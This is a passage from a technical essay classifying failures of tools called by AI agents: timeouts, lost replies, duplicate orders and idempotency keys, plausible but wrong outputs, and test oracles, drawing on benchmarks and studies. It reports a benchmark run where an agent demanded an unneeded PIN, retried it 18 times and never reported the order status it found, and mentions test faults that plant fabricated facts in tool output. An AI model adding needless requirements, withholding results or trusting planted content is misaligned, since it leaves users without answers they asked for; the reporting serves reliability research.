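| Tool result and cause | Domain | Detectability | Consistency | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's system is down for an hour, and the price tool sets the error flag and explains why | Content (no price) | Signaled | Consistent | Transient |
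| The supplier has closed its ordering service, and the order tool never answers again | Halt (silence) | Unsignaled by the tool, though the client's timer raises an error | Consistent | Permanent |
| A busy price tool returns the right price after nine seconds, and the client waits eight | Late timing | Unsignaled by the tool, though the client's timer raises an error | Inconsistent if other clients wait longer | Transient |
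| The price tool returns "N/A" for items without a price, and the schema requires a number | Content, outside the permitted set | Unsignaled by the tool, though a schema check catches it | Consistent | Permanent |
| The price tool returns a saved 11.40 euros that never expires, and the supplier charges 13.10 | Content, inside the permitted set | Unsignaled | Consistent | Permanent |
| Two machines share the price tool's work, and one of them has old prices | Content, inside the permitted set | Unsignaled | Inconsistent | Intermittent |
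| A search for people ignores a badly formatted filter for company size and returns everybody | Content, inside the permitted set | Unsignaled | Consistent | Permanent |
| An overloaded browser tool returns random fragments of pages at unpredictable times | Erratic | Unsignaled | Inconsistent | Intermittent |
| The order tool places the order correctly, fails to write its log and sets the error flag | None for the order itself | False alarm | Consistent | Transient if the log works next time |
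| The price tool returns "Service under maintenance" with a success status | Content or halt | Disputed | Consistent | Transient |
| A search returns an empty list with a success status | None or content | Unsignaled, if it is a failure | Consistent | Depends on the cause |

When one of two machines has outdated prices, a permanent fault causes an intermittent failure. The old prices stay on that machine until somebody updates them, but the agent receives them only when its request goes there. If the agent repeats the request and gets a different price, it knows that something is wrong, but not which price is right.

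### The empty list

An empty list is hard to classify because it may not be a failure. Suppose an agent searches for suppliers of a rare gasket. An empty list is the correct answer if there are none, but it is a content failure if the search tool has lost its connection to the database and returns an empty list by default.

Li and colleagues found a third possibility that is harder to judge. They searched a commercial database for people by seniority and company size. Searching for the seniority "vp" returned 28,417 results and searching for "vice_president" returned none, both with status 200. The service uses the abbreviation internally, but its published schema accepts any string.

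The vendor could say that the service worked, because the request was for records marked "vice_president" and the database contains none. On this view, the agent made the mistake. But the service is presumably meant to find people, and a caller who has only the schema could not have known which term to use. Under the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, that makes the empty list a failure caused by an omission in the specification. I can't tell from the reply which view is right, and the vendor has a fair point if it expects its customers to have a manual at hand.

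Whether an empty result is a failure also depends on whether the question presupposes an answer. Sethi and colleagues count empty results as failures, which is reasonable in their experiment because they ask for things like the balance of a particular account, and an existing account has a balance. But a search can correctly return nothing. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript SDK recommends that a tool report a missing record as an error, so that it signals a failure instead of returning an ambiguous empty reply. The error in its example lists the identifiers that do exist so that the model can choose one.

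Comparing several calls can sometimes resolve what a single call leaves unclear. For each parameter, Li and colleagues compare three requests: one without the parameter, one with a value known to work, and one with the doubtful value.

- If the doubtful value gives the same results as the working value, the service has understood it.
- If it gives nothing while the working value gives results, the service has probably failed to recognise it.
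- If it gives the same results as the request without the parameter, the service has ignored it.
- Any other result suggests that the service has interpreted the value as something else.

The last row of Li and colleagues' seniority search shows why the third comparison is useful. When they wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", they got 160,884 results, the same number as with no company size. They consider this more dangerous than an empty list, which at least looks suspicious.

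The method is limited for a working agent because it requires a value known to be valid, which the agent often lacks, and because it multiplies the number of calls. Live data also change between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042, so the researchers had to allow a small tolerance. The researchers work for Monid, a company that sells access to the services, and they reached all of them through it, so their sample reflects what Monid offers.

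### The maintenance message

A tool that returns "Service under maintenance" with a success status has failed, since the agent asked for a price and didn't get one. It is less clear whether the failure is signaled. A client that checks only the status and the error flag gets no warning, though a model that reads the text gets a clear one. Avižienis and colleagues require a warning signal at the service interface but do not require that a program be able to read it, so their definition allows either classification. Sethi and colleagues look for the report in the formal part of the reply, which would make this failure unsignaled.

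The failure domain is also uncertain. A single reply of this kind looks like a content failure, but if the tool returns the same sentence to every request for an hour, its external state has stopped changing and the failure fits the definition of a halt.

An agent's builder has to decide whether to add a component that searches replies for such text. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* gives "No results found" as another example of a soft failure, but that sentence may be the correct answer to a search. A component that always flags it will catch some broken tools but will also raise a false alarm whenever there was nothing to find.

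## Tools that stop, drop requests or answer late

If the agent places an order and gets no confirmation, the order tool may have crashed, the network may have lost a message, or the supplier may be busy. Cristian designed his classes for such problems, and they fit most of them well. The table gives the closest class for eight common cases.

| Trouble | Closest class | What the agent sees | What the class tells it to do |
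|---|---|---|---|
| Refused connection | Crash, reported by the computer the tool runs on | An immediate connection error | Try later or use another tool |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | Signaled failure, with the tool's state unknown | An error message | Check what changed before repeating an action |
| Rate limit (HTTP 429) | Signaled refusal | An error, often with a waiting time | Wait, then repeat |
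| Hang | Omission or crash | The client's timeout message | Repeat a question, but check before repeating an action |
| Slow reply | Late timing failure | The same timeout message, or a correct answer after a long wait | Allow more time and discard replies to old requests |
| Expired login | Signaled refusal | An error (HTTP 401 or 403) or a login page | Log in again or ask the user |
| Lost session | Amnesia or partial-amnesia crash | An unknown or empty basket | Find out what survived and rebuild the rest |
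| Removed or renamed tool | Halting crash, but signaled | A failed call, sometimes without the reason | Fetch the list of tools again |

A refused connection is the easiest case. If the order tool's program has stopped but its computer is still running, the operating system rejects new connections at once. The agent learns of the crash from the operating system, much as it would learn that a fail-stop processor had halted, and the tool never received the order. If the whole computer has lost power, nothing is left to reject the connection, so the crash looks like a hang to the agent.

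### Error messages as refusals

In Cristian's scheme, an error message from a tool, such as HTTP 500, is a signaled refusal and is handled as an exceptional return. The call ends with a notice of failure instead of a result, and the caller's code determines whether it can mask the failure. Programmers often say that a service returning such an error has crashed, but in Cristian's terms a crashed server answers nothing until it restarts.

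An agent can learn more from an error message than from no response. A rate limit error often includes a waiting time, and it normally means that the service has not carried out the request. If the documented limit is 100 requests a minute and the agent sends 101, the service hasn't failed by refusing the last one, because its specification requires the refusal.

Some error messages don't show whether an action was completed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine language models on LIMBO, a set of six simulated services with twelve kinds of deliberate fault. In LIMBO, a rate limit, a 503 error ("service unavailable") or a complaint about a renamed field always means that nothing happened, and agents duplicated an action in only 0.4 per cent of runs with these errors. A 500 error can mean that the request failed, or that it succeeded and something went wrong afterwards. When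 the action had been completed despite a 500 error, six frontier models duplicated it in 8 per cent of runs and two weaker models in 47 per cent. Errors from real services are a less reliable guide to what happened than LIMBO's, because a gateway can return an error after it has passed a request on.

An agent can also mishandle a clear refusal. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on simulated business systems, includes a run in which Grok 4.6 only had to look up the status of an order. The agent asked for a PIN that the task did not require, and the program playing the customer made one up. The agent submitted this PIN 18 times, received a 403 error each time, and ran into the ten-minute limit. During these attempts it had looked up the order and found that it was delivered, but it never reported this, so the login tool's refusal led to a timeout for the user.

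### Dead or slow

Silence is harder to interpret. Powell sets out what a caller needs to know to draw any conclusion from it. He uses the same two bounds as Cristian but calls them Δ (the longest time a message takes in one direction) and σ (the longest time the tool takes to react). A reply from the price tool should arrive within 2Δ + σ, or five seconds without Cristian's safety margin. What the agent can conclude after five seconds of silence depends on how firm the two bounds are:

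- If either bound is missing, the agent can conclude nothing. Powell calls this the time-free model. The tool may have stopped, or the tool or a message may be very slow.
- If both bounds exist but neither is certain to hold, something has failed. It could be the request, the tool or the reply.
- If Δ is certain to hold, the network is innocent and the tool has failed.

Even in the last case, the tool may be running slowly and have exceeded σ. The agent can conclude that the tool has stopped only if a running tool is also certain to stay within σ.

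The one "irrefutable justification" Powell gives for relying on Δ is that each process has a private network. An agent that calls a supplier over the internet has no such network, and most tools don't state a σ. A tool that runs as a program on the agent's own computer comes closer, because the client can check through the operating system whether the program is still running.

Many ordinary services make no promises about response time. Cristian and Fetzer (1999), in *The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model*, note that such a service becomes "de facto 'timed'" once a program or person that depends on it chooses a timeout. Reaching the timeout means only that the service has failed by the caller's standard, and the caller still can't tell whether it has stopped. In their model, messages can get lost or arrive late, processes can crash or run slowly, and nothing limits how often this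 happens. They show that programs can still do useful things, such as electing a leader, as long as the system has stable periods. The equivalent for an agent is to choose a next step that is right whether the tool has stopped or is just slow.

### When the framework sets the timeout

The agent's framework usually sets the timeout, and the model receives only a notice that it has expired. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that clients put a time limit on every request. When the limit passes, the client should cancel the request, stop waiting and ignore any later reply. A correct price that arrives late is therefore an omission for the model, although a client with a longer limit would have received it.

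The client may restart its timeout whenever the server reports progress, which helps distinguish a busy tool from one that has stopped. The client should still enforce a maximum total wait, since a faulty server could report progress forever.

Cancelling a request doesn't undo it. The cancellation may arrive after the order tool has placed the order, and the server may ignore it if the work is finished or can't be stopped. Over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the connection that would have carried the reply, so the server can't distinguish a deliberate cancellation from a network fault and must treat any disconnection as a cancellation.

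Since July 2026, a Model Context Protocol client can no longer resume a broken reply stream. It must send the request again under a new request ID, according to the protocol's list of changes (2026). The server cannot use the new ID to recognise a repeated order.

A slow tool can avoid long silences by replying before it has finished. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) describes an extension in which the server answers a long request with a task handle, which the client uses to check progress. Each check is a short request, so the client notices sooner if the server has gone, and if an answer is lost, the client only has to repeat the check. But the reply that carries the handle can still get lost.

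An agent's builder should at least set the time limit separately for each tool. It also helps to state in the timeout message how long the client waited and that the outcome is unknown. A slow web page may not cause a timeout, because a browser tool can return the page before details such as prices have loaded. The agent then gets an incomplete page instead of an error.

### Lost sessions and missing tools

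A session is the data a service keeps about one user's visit, such as a login or a half-filled basket. If the order tool loses the session when it restarts, it has had an amnesia or partial-amnesia crash. When the restart falls between two calls, the agent has no sign of it until a later call finds the basket unknown or empty. Repeating the last request won't help, because the state it relied on is gone. Starting over may duplicate an order that survived the crash.

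Until July 2026, the Model Context Protocol had built-in sessions. The server issued a session number, which the client included in every request. This number tied the client to one copy of the server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, servers that used these sessions had to keep connection data in memory. A client could therefore lose its session when the server restarted, even if the tool's database was intact.

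The current protocol has no sessions, so the order tool relies on the basket identifier, or handle, that the model includes in its calls. Amnesia is still possible, but the model can now identify the lost basket. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends stating in the tool's description how long baskets last and returning an "unknown handle" error when a handle isn't recognized. For servers without logins, it also recommends long random handles for security. These would also prevent the accident with basket 17, where a restarted tool gave the same number to another customer.

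An expired login looks like a crash, but it is a refusal if the service ends every login after an hour by design. Repeating the request is pointless until somebody logs in again. Websites often signal this badly, for example by returning a login form with a success status.

A tool that its operators have removed resembles a halting crash, since the old name will never work again. But the server still works and immediately returns a protocol error for the unknown tool, which the client might not pass to the model. Treating a renamed tool as a halting crash is also misleading, because the agent should respond to such a crash by looking for a substitute elsewhere, while the renamed tool is still available on the same server.

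A renamed tool is better described as a case where the agent has an outdated specification. Servers can announce changes to their tool list, but only to clients that have subscribed. Other clients may keep using a stored list for as long as the server permits, which is five minutes in the protocol's example.

### An order placed and a reply lost

An order tool's response has two parts, the output and the change of state, and the tool can get one right without the other. If it places an order for 40 filters and the confirmation gets lost, the filters are on their way but the agent receives no notice of it. "Omission" describes the output correctly but may suggest that nothing happened, so the two parts need separate entries: output omitted, state change correct. If the network lost the confirmation, the tool worked properly and the failure occurred in the network link.

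Suppose the client times out eight seconds after sending an order for 40 filters. The order may never have reached the supplier, the supplier may have accepted it, or it may be in a queue and go through 90 seconds later. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. The table shows how many filters the workshop ends up with.

| Agent's next step | Order never arrived | Order placed, reply lost | Order still in the queue |
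|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Orders again at once | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Checks the list of orders and orders again if it is empty | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Orders again with the same idempotency key | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An idempotency key is a label that the client attaches to a request. The server carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original outcome. The client has to attach the key to the first attempt, before it knows whether anything will go wrong.

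*RetryBench* (2026) grades models in much the same way as this table. It records one decision and replays it in every hidden situation consistent with the information the model had. A model therefore gets no credit for a reckless retry that happens to work, and a model that always leaves the matter unresolved doesn't get full marks for caution.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking first prevents many duplicates. But checking fails if the order is still in the queue, and Li proves that every policy based on checking alone has this weakness. Let T be the time within which the policy completes the purchase if the order never arrived, λ the delay before a new order appears in the list, and δ the time the original order spends in the queue. If δ is greater than T + λ, the policy orders twice. When the original order never arrived,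 the agent can complete the purchase only by ordering again. Until a queued order appears in the list, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the order had never arrived, so it orders again in that case too.

The experiments on LIMBO follow this pattern. The frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs when only the reply was lost, because they checked first, but in 56 per cent when the original request took effect 90 seconds later. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the request still caused a duplicate, nearly always because they had allowed time for the list to update but not for the original request to finish.

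With an automatic wait of two minutes, the success rate rose to 99 per cent when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, it was only 84 per cent even with an hour's wait. Keys worked much better than waiting. Once every action accepted a key, duplicates from late requests fell from 61 to 9 per cent across four models, and none of the 432 repeats with the original key caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key.

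Frontier models duplicated actions less often when they had no list to check (13 per cent) than when they had one (28 to 31 per cent). Without a list, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. Li chose the faults and told the agents to do everything exactly once, so these rates don't predict how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

An agent that wants to repeat an action should reuse the original key if there is one. Otherwise, it should first check whether the action already happened, wait out any known delay, or ask a person.

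### Avoiding duplicates and recovering the outcome

Preventing a second order doesn't tell the agent whether the first one exists. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the two separately. Xu built a runtime, a program that sits between the model and the tools, with five safeguards:

- It refuses any action without valid authority.
- It records each action in a ledger on disk before sending it, and again on completion.
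- It gives each action a fixed key, which the target uses to reject repeats.
- After a crash, it asks the target whether the action took place. Xu calls this reconciliation.
- It saves evidence of each result in a form that reveals tampering.

Xu compared the full runtime with three simpler versions and with three others that each lacked one part: the ledger, reconciliation or tamper protection. The simplest version had no safeguards and acted even without authority. The second only checked authority, and the third also kept a lasting log.

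The ten injected faults covered every stage of an action. Before the target acted, the authority could be invalid, or the runtime could crash either just after reserving the action in the ledger or just before the action took effect. After it acted, the reply could be lost or delayed, the runtime could crash before recording completion, or it could fail to save the evidence or the final ledger entry. The other three faults were a pause or stop, a repeated request, and altered evidence. Most of these faults occur on the agent's side, which the classical tables for a tool leave out.

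Two language models, recorded as glm-5-3-flash and deepseek-v4-1-flash, each answered 24 constructed cases twice. Xu replayed the 96 responses, which contained 42 distinct proposals, in every version of the runtime. No model ran during the trials, so they did not test how a model reacts to a failure. The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case to a new state if it was still in the expected old state. A separate database recorded what happened at the target.

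Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux: 4,000 without faults, 2,250 with faults, 1,075 with a part of the runtime missing, and 188 on recovery. The main counts were the same on both:

| Outcome | Full runtime | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without any safeguards |
| Repeated actions after a crash or a repeated request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
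| Repeated actions after a lost or delayed reply | 0 of 100 | 66 of 100 in each simpler version |
| Actions without a final ledger entry | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |
| Outcome unknown after a crash that followed the action | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Tampering detected | 89 of 89 | 0 of 89 without tamper protection |

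The study's title comes from the version without reconciliation. That version never repeated an action, but whenever a crash followed an action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. It was also unable to determine this after lost or delayed replies, in all 100 trials on Linux and all 99 on Windows that produced a result.

The lost-reply figures come from 500 supplementary trials on each system. Xu designed these after the other results were known, because it wasn't possible to verify that the fault had occurred as intended in the original trials. The simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update but none of the case transitions, because the target rejected a second transition from a state the case had already left. An order tool could get similar protection by submitting a basket only if it is still open.

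The safeguards cut the runtime's speed to about a seventh, from 319 to 42 actions a second on Linux and from 21 to 3 on Windows. When Xu made evidence writes fail, the full runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because the safeguards kept it from marking an action complete without the evidence. In the dedicated recovery trials, the runtime recovered in all 138 applicable cases, with a median time of about one second on Windows and 0.3 seconds on Linux.

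These clear-cut counts come from limited evidence. The lost-reply trials used 12 cases, of which 8 favoured the full runtime over the version without safeguards and 4 showed no difference. The same researcher built the runtime, the target and the database used to judge the results, and each trial ran on a single computer. The paper is an unreviewed preprint without public data. Some results also follow almost directly from the design, since a runtime without a ledger cannot make a final ledger entry.

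Whether idempotency amounts to recovery also depends on what happens to a repeated request. Xu's runtime reports a repeated request for an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of sending it on. Li proves that if a service answers a repeated key with the original outcome, a client can resend until it gets an answer without causing a duplicate. If the order tool works like that, the agent can also find out whether the filters are on their way by resending the order with the same key.

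## Wrong but valid outputs and the limits of the hierarchy

The workshop's price tool returned 11.40 euros for a filter that cost 13.10. Longer timeouts and idempotency keys would not have helped, because the reply arrived on time, fitted the output schema and carried no error flag. Several recent test suites put such outputs in a separate category, often called semantic faults because the meaning is wrong even though the form is right. *Claw-Eval* (2026) injects rate limits, server errors and delays at random while an agent works, but builds its semantic faults into the tasks, so a repeated call returns the same outdated article. *AgentCheck* (2026) separates faults in running a tool from faults in data quality, which come without an error code. Its data faults are an outdated value, conflicting values from two tools, an answer to a different question and an empty result.

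Researchers disagree about which faults count as semantic. *Claw-Eval* includes stale data and inconsistent outputs. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) lists stale context and contradictory evidence among the detectable faults, and reserves the semantic label for plausible outputs that violate a task's success criterion. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, claims to have found a class of failure specific to systems built on language models. If Wu is right, the classical classes don't cover every failure of these systems.

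### The case that nothing is missing

The argument against a gap has four steps:

1. A server fails when it does not behave as specified.
2. A wrong output departs from the specification.
3. Cristian defines a wrong output as a value failure, so every wrong output is a value failure.
4. Arbitrary failure covers anything left over, because it includes every behaviour.

For some tools, a wrong but valid output is clearly a value failure. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave language models a broken calculator that might return 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5. Arithmetic determines the correct answer, 25, so each of these outputs is a value failure, and calling it semantic adds no information.

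Plausible wrong outputs are also much older than language models. In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, Natella, Winter and colleagues (2020) cite a study of more than 2,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, the Mozilla suite and the Apache web server. The largest group were "semantic bugs", in which a program departs from its requirements or from what its programmers intended. Most of these bugs affected the program's results instead of simply crashing it. Natella and colleagues also injected faults into C and C++ components. The components often returned corrupted data without an exception or error code, and most of the corrupted values were only slightly off.

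The word "semantic" also does not identify a cause. The experiments in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) simulated hardware faults by flipping random bits. In some runs, Qwen3.6-27B stayed fluent and produced well-formed actions but misread a number or changed a transaction without justification. Hardware faults, the oldest concern of dependability research, can therefore produce the outputs that the new category is meant to capture.

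Wu's main example also fits the old scheme if each step is classified separately. A web request failed with status 400, and a logging bug wrote the error page into a cache that should have held content. A language model read the cache and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent this to its user as a routine digest. The web service had signaled its failure, the cache turned it into a value failure by supplying the error text as content, and the user received an unsignaled content failure. Cristian had already described failures that change class as they move up through a system.

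Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The name describes a new way of producing false output. An ordinary program that expected a list of articles would probably have stopped at the error page or produced obvious rubbish, whereas the model produced a readable report. That makes the failure harder to notice, but it doesn't make it a new class of failure. The evidence is also thin, with only four incidents in one personal assistant. The assistant's operator classified them with help from Claude, which also drafted the paper, and no independent annotator checked the classifications.

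The weak point of the four-step argument is the second step. It assumes that the specification says enough to show which outputs are wrong.

### A loose description

Suppose the price tool's entire description is "Gets price info for an item". If the agent asks about a filter and gets the price of a gasket, the tool has clearly violated that description. But last week's price, the price per unit for an order of 500, and a price in Swiss francs might all count as "price info", so nobody can show from the description alone that these outputs violate it.

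Many real descriptions are no better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 whose descriptions gave wrong meanings for parameters. They also found 3,093 that did not describe their return values, so an output could hardly contradict the description.

For the servers with wrong parameter meanings, either the description or the code could be at fault. Wang and colleagues define an accurate description as one that matches the implementation, so they would correct the description. Under Cristian's definition, the code is at fault. Suppose the price tool is described as returning a price with tax, but the code leaves the tax out. If the maker meant to quote prices before tax, one sentence of the description needs changing. If the maker forgot about tax, the code needs changing. Avižienis and colleagues can distinguish these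 cases because they judge a service by its intended function. But the agent gets the same number in both cases and has no access to the maker's intentions.

### A tool that meets its specification and misses the need

A price in another currency, like a price without tax, can comply with a tool's specification and still lead the agent to overspend. Suppose the price tool reads the supplier's Swiss catalogue and returns 11.40, a price in francs. If the tool's description says prices are in francs, the tool has worked, and an agent that reads them as euros has made a mistake. If the description says prices are in euros, the tool has had a value failure. If the description doesn't mention a currency, but the makers built the tool for buyers who pay in euros, the specification is at fault.

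The first step of the argument therefore depends on an unstated choice of standard. Cristian compares the output with the specification, Avižienis and colleagues with the function, and Iannillo and colleagues with what the client expects. By the last standard, any output that doesn't meet the agent's expectations is a tool failure, and the argument holds in every case. However, this standard also makes a tool's maker responsible for needs nobody mentioned.

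Sun and colleagues offer a measure that depends on the task. Let o be the tool's output, o* the correct output and d(o, o*) the distance between them. The error is critical only if

d(o, o*) > ε,

where ε is the largest deviation that leaves the result of the task unharmed. In their example, a robot's object detector mistakes a tomato for an apple. This matters if the robot has to fetch the tomato, while a mistake about some bread in the same picture would matter less. For a buyer with a limit of 12 euros, a reported price of 11.40 is harmless if the true price is 11.80 and critical if it is 13.10. For an accountant checking an invoice, even a cent may be too much.

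This is a sensible way to decide which errors an agent has to catch, but it doesn't establish whether the tool has failed, because ε depends on the task and the user. It also assumes that o* exists.

### An answer that used to be true

On Tuesday, the tool returned Friday's price of 11.40 euros. Although the price was outdated, this was not a timing failure, because lateness is measured from the request and the tool answered within a second. If the tool is supposed to return the current price, according to its description, then it returned a wrong value.

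Suppose the description says instead that prices may be up to 48 hours old. The supplier raised the price on Monday, so on Tuesday the tool can return the old price of 11.40 and still comply. The agent then overspends because it treated a recent price as current. If the description doesn't mention age, then whether the tool failed depends, again, on what its makers intended. It should presumably report what the supplier will charge if it was built for placing orders, but it needn't if it was built for studying past prices.

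Stale data can also come from a different service than the one the agent called. In one of *Claw-Eval*'s tasks on stale data, a user's VPN, a private connection to a company's network, will not connect. Suppose an agent searches the company's help articles and finds instructions for a server that the company replaced last year. The search tool worked correctly, because it found the matching article and returned it unaltered. The collection of articles has failed if its purpose is to tell employees how to connect today. Repeating the search or replacing the search tool won't help.

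### A correct answer to the wrong request

If the agent enters a gasket's item number by mistake and receives the gasket's price, the tool has worked correctly. Avižienis and colleagues would call the mistaken request an interaction fault, an external fault that reaches the tool from its environment during use. Sun and colleagues note that tools typically reject malformed inputs with an error message, but that well-formed inputs with the wrong content can produce wrong results that pass unnoticed into later steps.

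The paper lists three conditions for an accurate output: the input is accurate, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool itself works. The text says that the output is accurate "if and only if" all three hold, but the formula states only that the three together are enough. The weaker claim is correct because two mistakes can cancel out. For example, an agent looking up the price of a filter might enter the wrong item number and receive an outdated price that happens to match the filter's actual price.

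*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately creates wrong requests. After the model writes its first tool call, the experimenters replace one argument with another valid value, such as Manchester for London, a date 180 days away or a different patient's identifier. The tool answers the altered request correctly, but appears to have failed when its answer is compared with the request the model wrote. The fault occurs between the model and the tool, so whether it counts as a tool failure depends on whether the tool's boundary includes the connection between them.

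*AgentCheck* includes the reverse case, a fault in which the tool answers a different question. If the agent asks about a filter and the tool returns the price of a gasket, that is a value failure. The replies in the two cases could be identical, and only comparing each with its request can distinguish them. The comparison works only if the reply names the item, because a bare "4.20" could occur in either case.

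Sometimes the tool is partly responsible for a wrong output. Suppose item numbers have eight digits, the agent sends seven, and the tool returns the price of the nearest match. If the tool's specification requires it to reject invalid numbers, returning a price is a value failure, even though the agent made the first mistake.

### Web pages that nobody vouched for

A browser tool's job is to deliver a page as the website serves it. If a blog post gives the wrong price for the filter, say 10.90 euros, the browser tool has still worked. The blog has arguably not failed either, since its author never undertook to supply prices to anyone. Dependability terms describe services, and much of what an agent reads on the web is not provided as a service to it.

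The same holds if somebody planted the falsehood. One of *AgentCheck*'s security faults embeds a fabricated fact in a tool's output. If an attacker put that fact on a web page, a browser that returns the page unaltered meets its specification. The agent still needs protection from the content, but repairing the browser won't provide it.

Outputs can also conflict when every service is right. In another *Claw-Eval* task, a to-do service lists work due on days when the calendar shows a full-day training course, a company meeting and a client visit. The agent should notice the scheduling conflict, but each service is consistent on its own and no tool has failed.

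Some websites answer a request for a missing product with a page that says "Sorry, we couldn't find this item" and the success code 200. Web developers call this a soft 404, because 404 is the correct code for a missing page. The HTTP standard is the specification here, since it defines the codes, so the wrong code is a value failure by the website even though the page's text is correct. A browser tool that passes on both the text and the code has worked correctly.

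A website may show visitors a bot check, which asks them to prove they are human, before it shows them the product page, and it may send this check with a success code. The site is then working as intended, because its owner wants to keep programs out. Whether the agent's tool has failed depends on how the tool is described. It has done its job if it is described as a tool that "returns the content served at an address", but not if it "returns the product page", because it returned something else and reported success.

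**Shortened pages.** Many browser tools cut long pages to fit the model's context window. If the cut removes the condition "for orders of 500 or more", the agent sees only "from 10.90 euros", even though every remaining word is true to the original. If the tool's description states the limit, the agent has been warned, but a tool that is described as returning the whole page and cuts it without notice has a value failure. Wu reports a related case in which a messaging program folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters, a limit its makers had not documented. Nothing on the sender's side showed the folding, but users saw every long message in a different form.

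### A language model as a tool

An agent may also call another language model, for example to translate a data sheet or suggest a replacement part. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied silent errors in serving frameworks, the programs that run such models for many users. They ran the same question about the cost of a food order through two frameworks. One gave 29 dollars and the other, vLLM, gave 100. vLLM had a bug in its attention computation, the part of a model that relates words to one another. The bug reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard test by nearly 30 per cent without causing an error or warning, and developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places.

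A serving framework has an unusually exact specification. It should compute what the model's definition prescribes, apart from small rounding differences. Gu and colleagues therefore use a trusted reference implementation to locate bugs, and by that standard the 100 dollars are a value failure. If the reference implementation had also returned 100, the framework would have worked correctly, and the wrong sum would have been a failure of the model, or of whoever offered it as a tool for doing sums.

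Invented answers belong at this upper level. If a tool's description says it returns "the manufacturer's part number" and the model behind it invents one, the tool has a value failure. If the description says only "asks a language model for suggestions", the same output matches the description. There may still be a specification failure, because an invented number is useless to anyone looking for a part. If the agent asks which filter is best for a small workshop, several answers may be defensible and no single correct value exists.

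### What the label "arbitrary failure" allows a designer to do

A defender of the hierarchy can answer that arbitrary failure includes every possible misbehaviour, so it covers all of these cases. Some research on groups of cooperating agents uses the label this broadly. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an agent as Byzantine even if it follows the protocol and gives wrong answers only through internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) places wrong model outputs at the opposite end of the hierarchy, as crash faults, on the grounds that they are incorrect but not hostile.

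The crash label is wrong because a crashed server gives no answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* uses a majority vote among 2f + 1 agents to tolerate f faulty ones, which makes sense only because faulty agents do return wrong answers.

The arbitrary label is correct for value failures, but it does not cover wrong results from tools that meet their specifications. Suppose the workshop asks three price tools and takes the majority answer, so that it can tolerate an arbitrary failure in any one of them. All three return 11.40 euros before tax, as their specifications require. No tool has failed and the vote is unanimous, but the manager will pay 13.68 euros with tax. The vote would also miss the error if the agent sent all three tools the wrong item number.

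Voting also needs working components to give matching answers. Three working models might recommend three different filters, and three working price tools might disagree because the supplier changed the price between calls. In both cases, an answer that differs from the others doesn't show that a component is faulty. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) makes a similar point about the classical methods for reaching agreement. Their guarantees apply to deterministic algorithms, and it is unclear how far they carry over to language models, whose answers vary from run to run. In the paper's experiments, agents try to settle on a common number when none of them prefers any particular one, so success shows that they agreed but doesn't test whether they can find a correct answer.

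When there is no correct value to compare with, the designer can still act on the label by limiting what a wrong answer can do. The order tool can refuse to spend more than 480 euros, or the manager can approve each purchase. Neither requires knowing the right price. But "anything may happen" doesn't help the designer decide which wrong values to prepare for. Natella and colleagues found that corrupted data from faulty software followed regular patterns, with many small deviations and few flipped bits. A designer can prepare better by expecting prices that are slightly off, out of date or in the wrong currency than by expecting any value at all.

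### The oracle problem

Software testers have long faced the difficulty of recognising a wrong answer. They call any procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and the challenge of finding one is the test oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to a paper by William Howden from 1978. They sort oracles by where the knowledge comes from:

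- A specified oracle uses a formal specification.
- A derived oracle uses something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between its outputs.
- An implicit oracle uses general knowledge to detect "obvious" faults, such as a crash.
- When nothing can be automated, a person has to judge.

This explains why the classical hierarchy seems not to cover wrong values. It does have a class for them, but a client needs to know something about the right value to tell whether an output belongs in that class. The earlier classes don't require this knowledge, because a client can notice a crash, an omission or a late reply with a clock.

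Barr and colleagues also define soundness and completeness for oracles. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts behaviour a, and let G(a) mean that a is correct. G is the "ground truth", which nobody knows except in trivial cases. The oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it accepts everything correct. A check against a well-written output schema is complete but not sound, since it also accepts the outdated 11.40.

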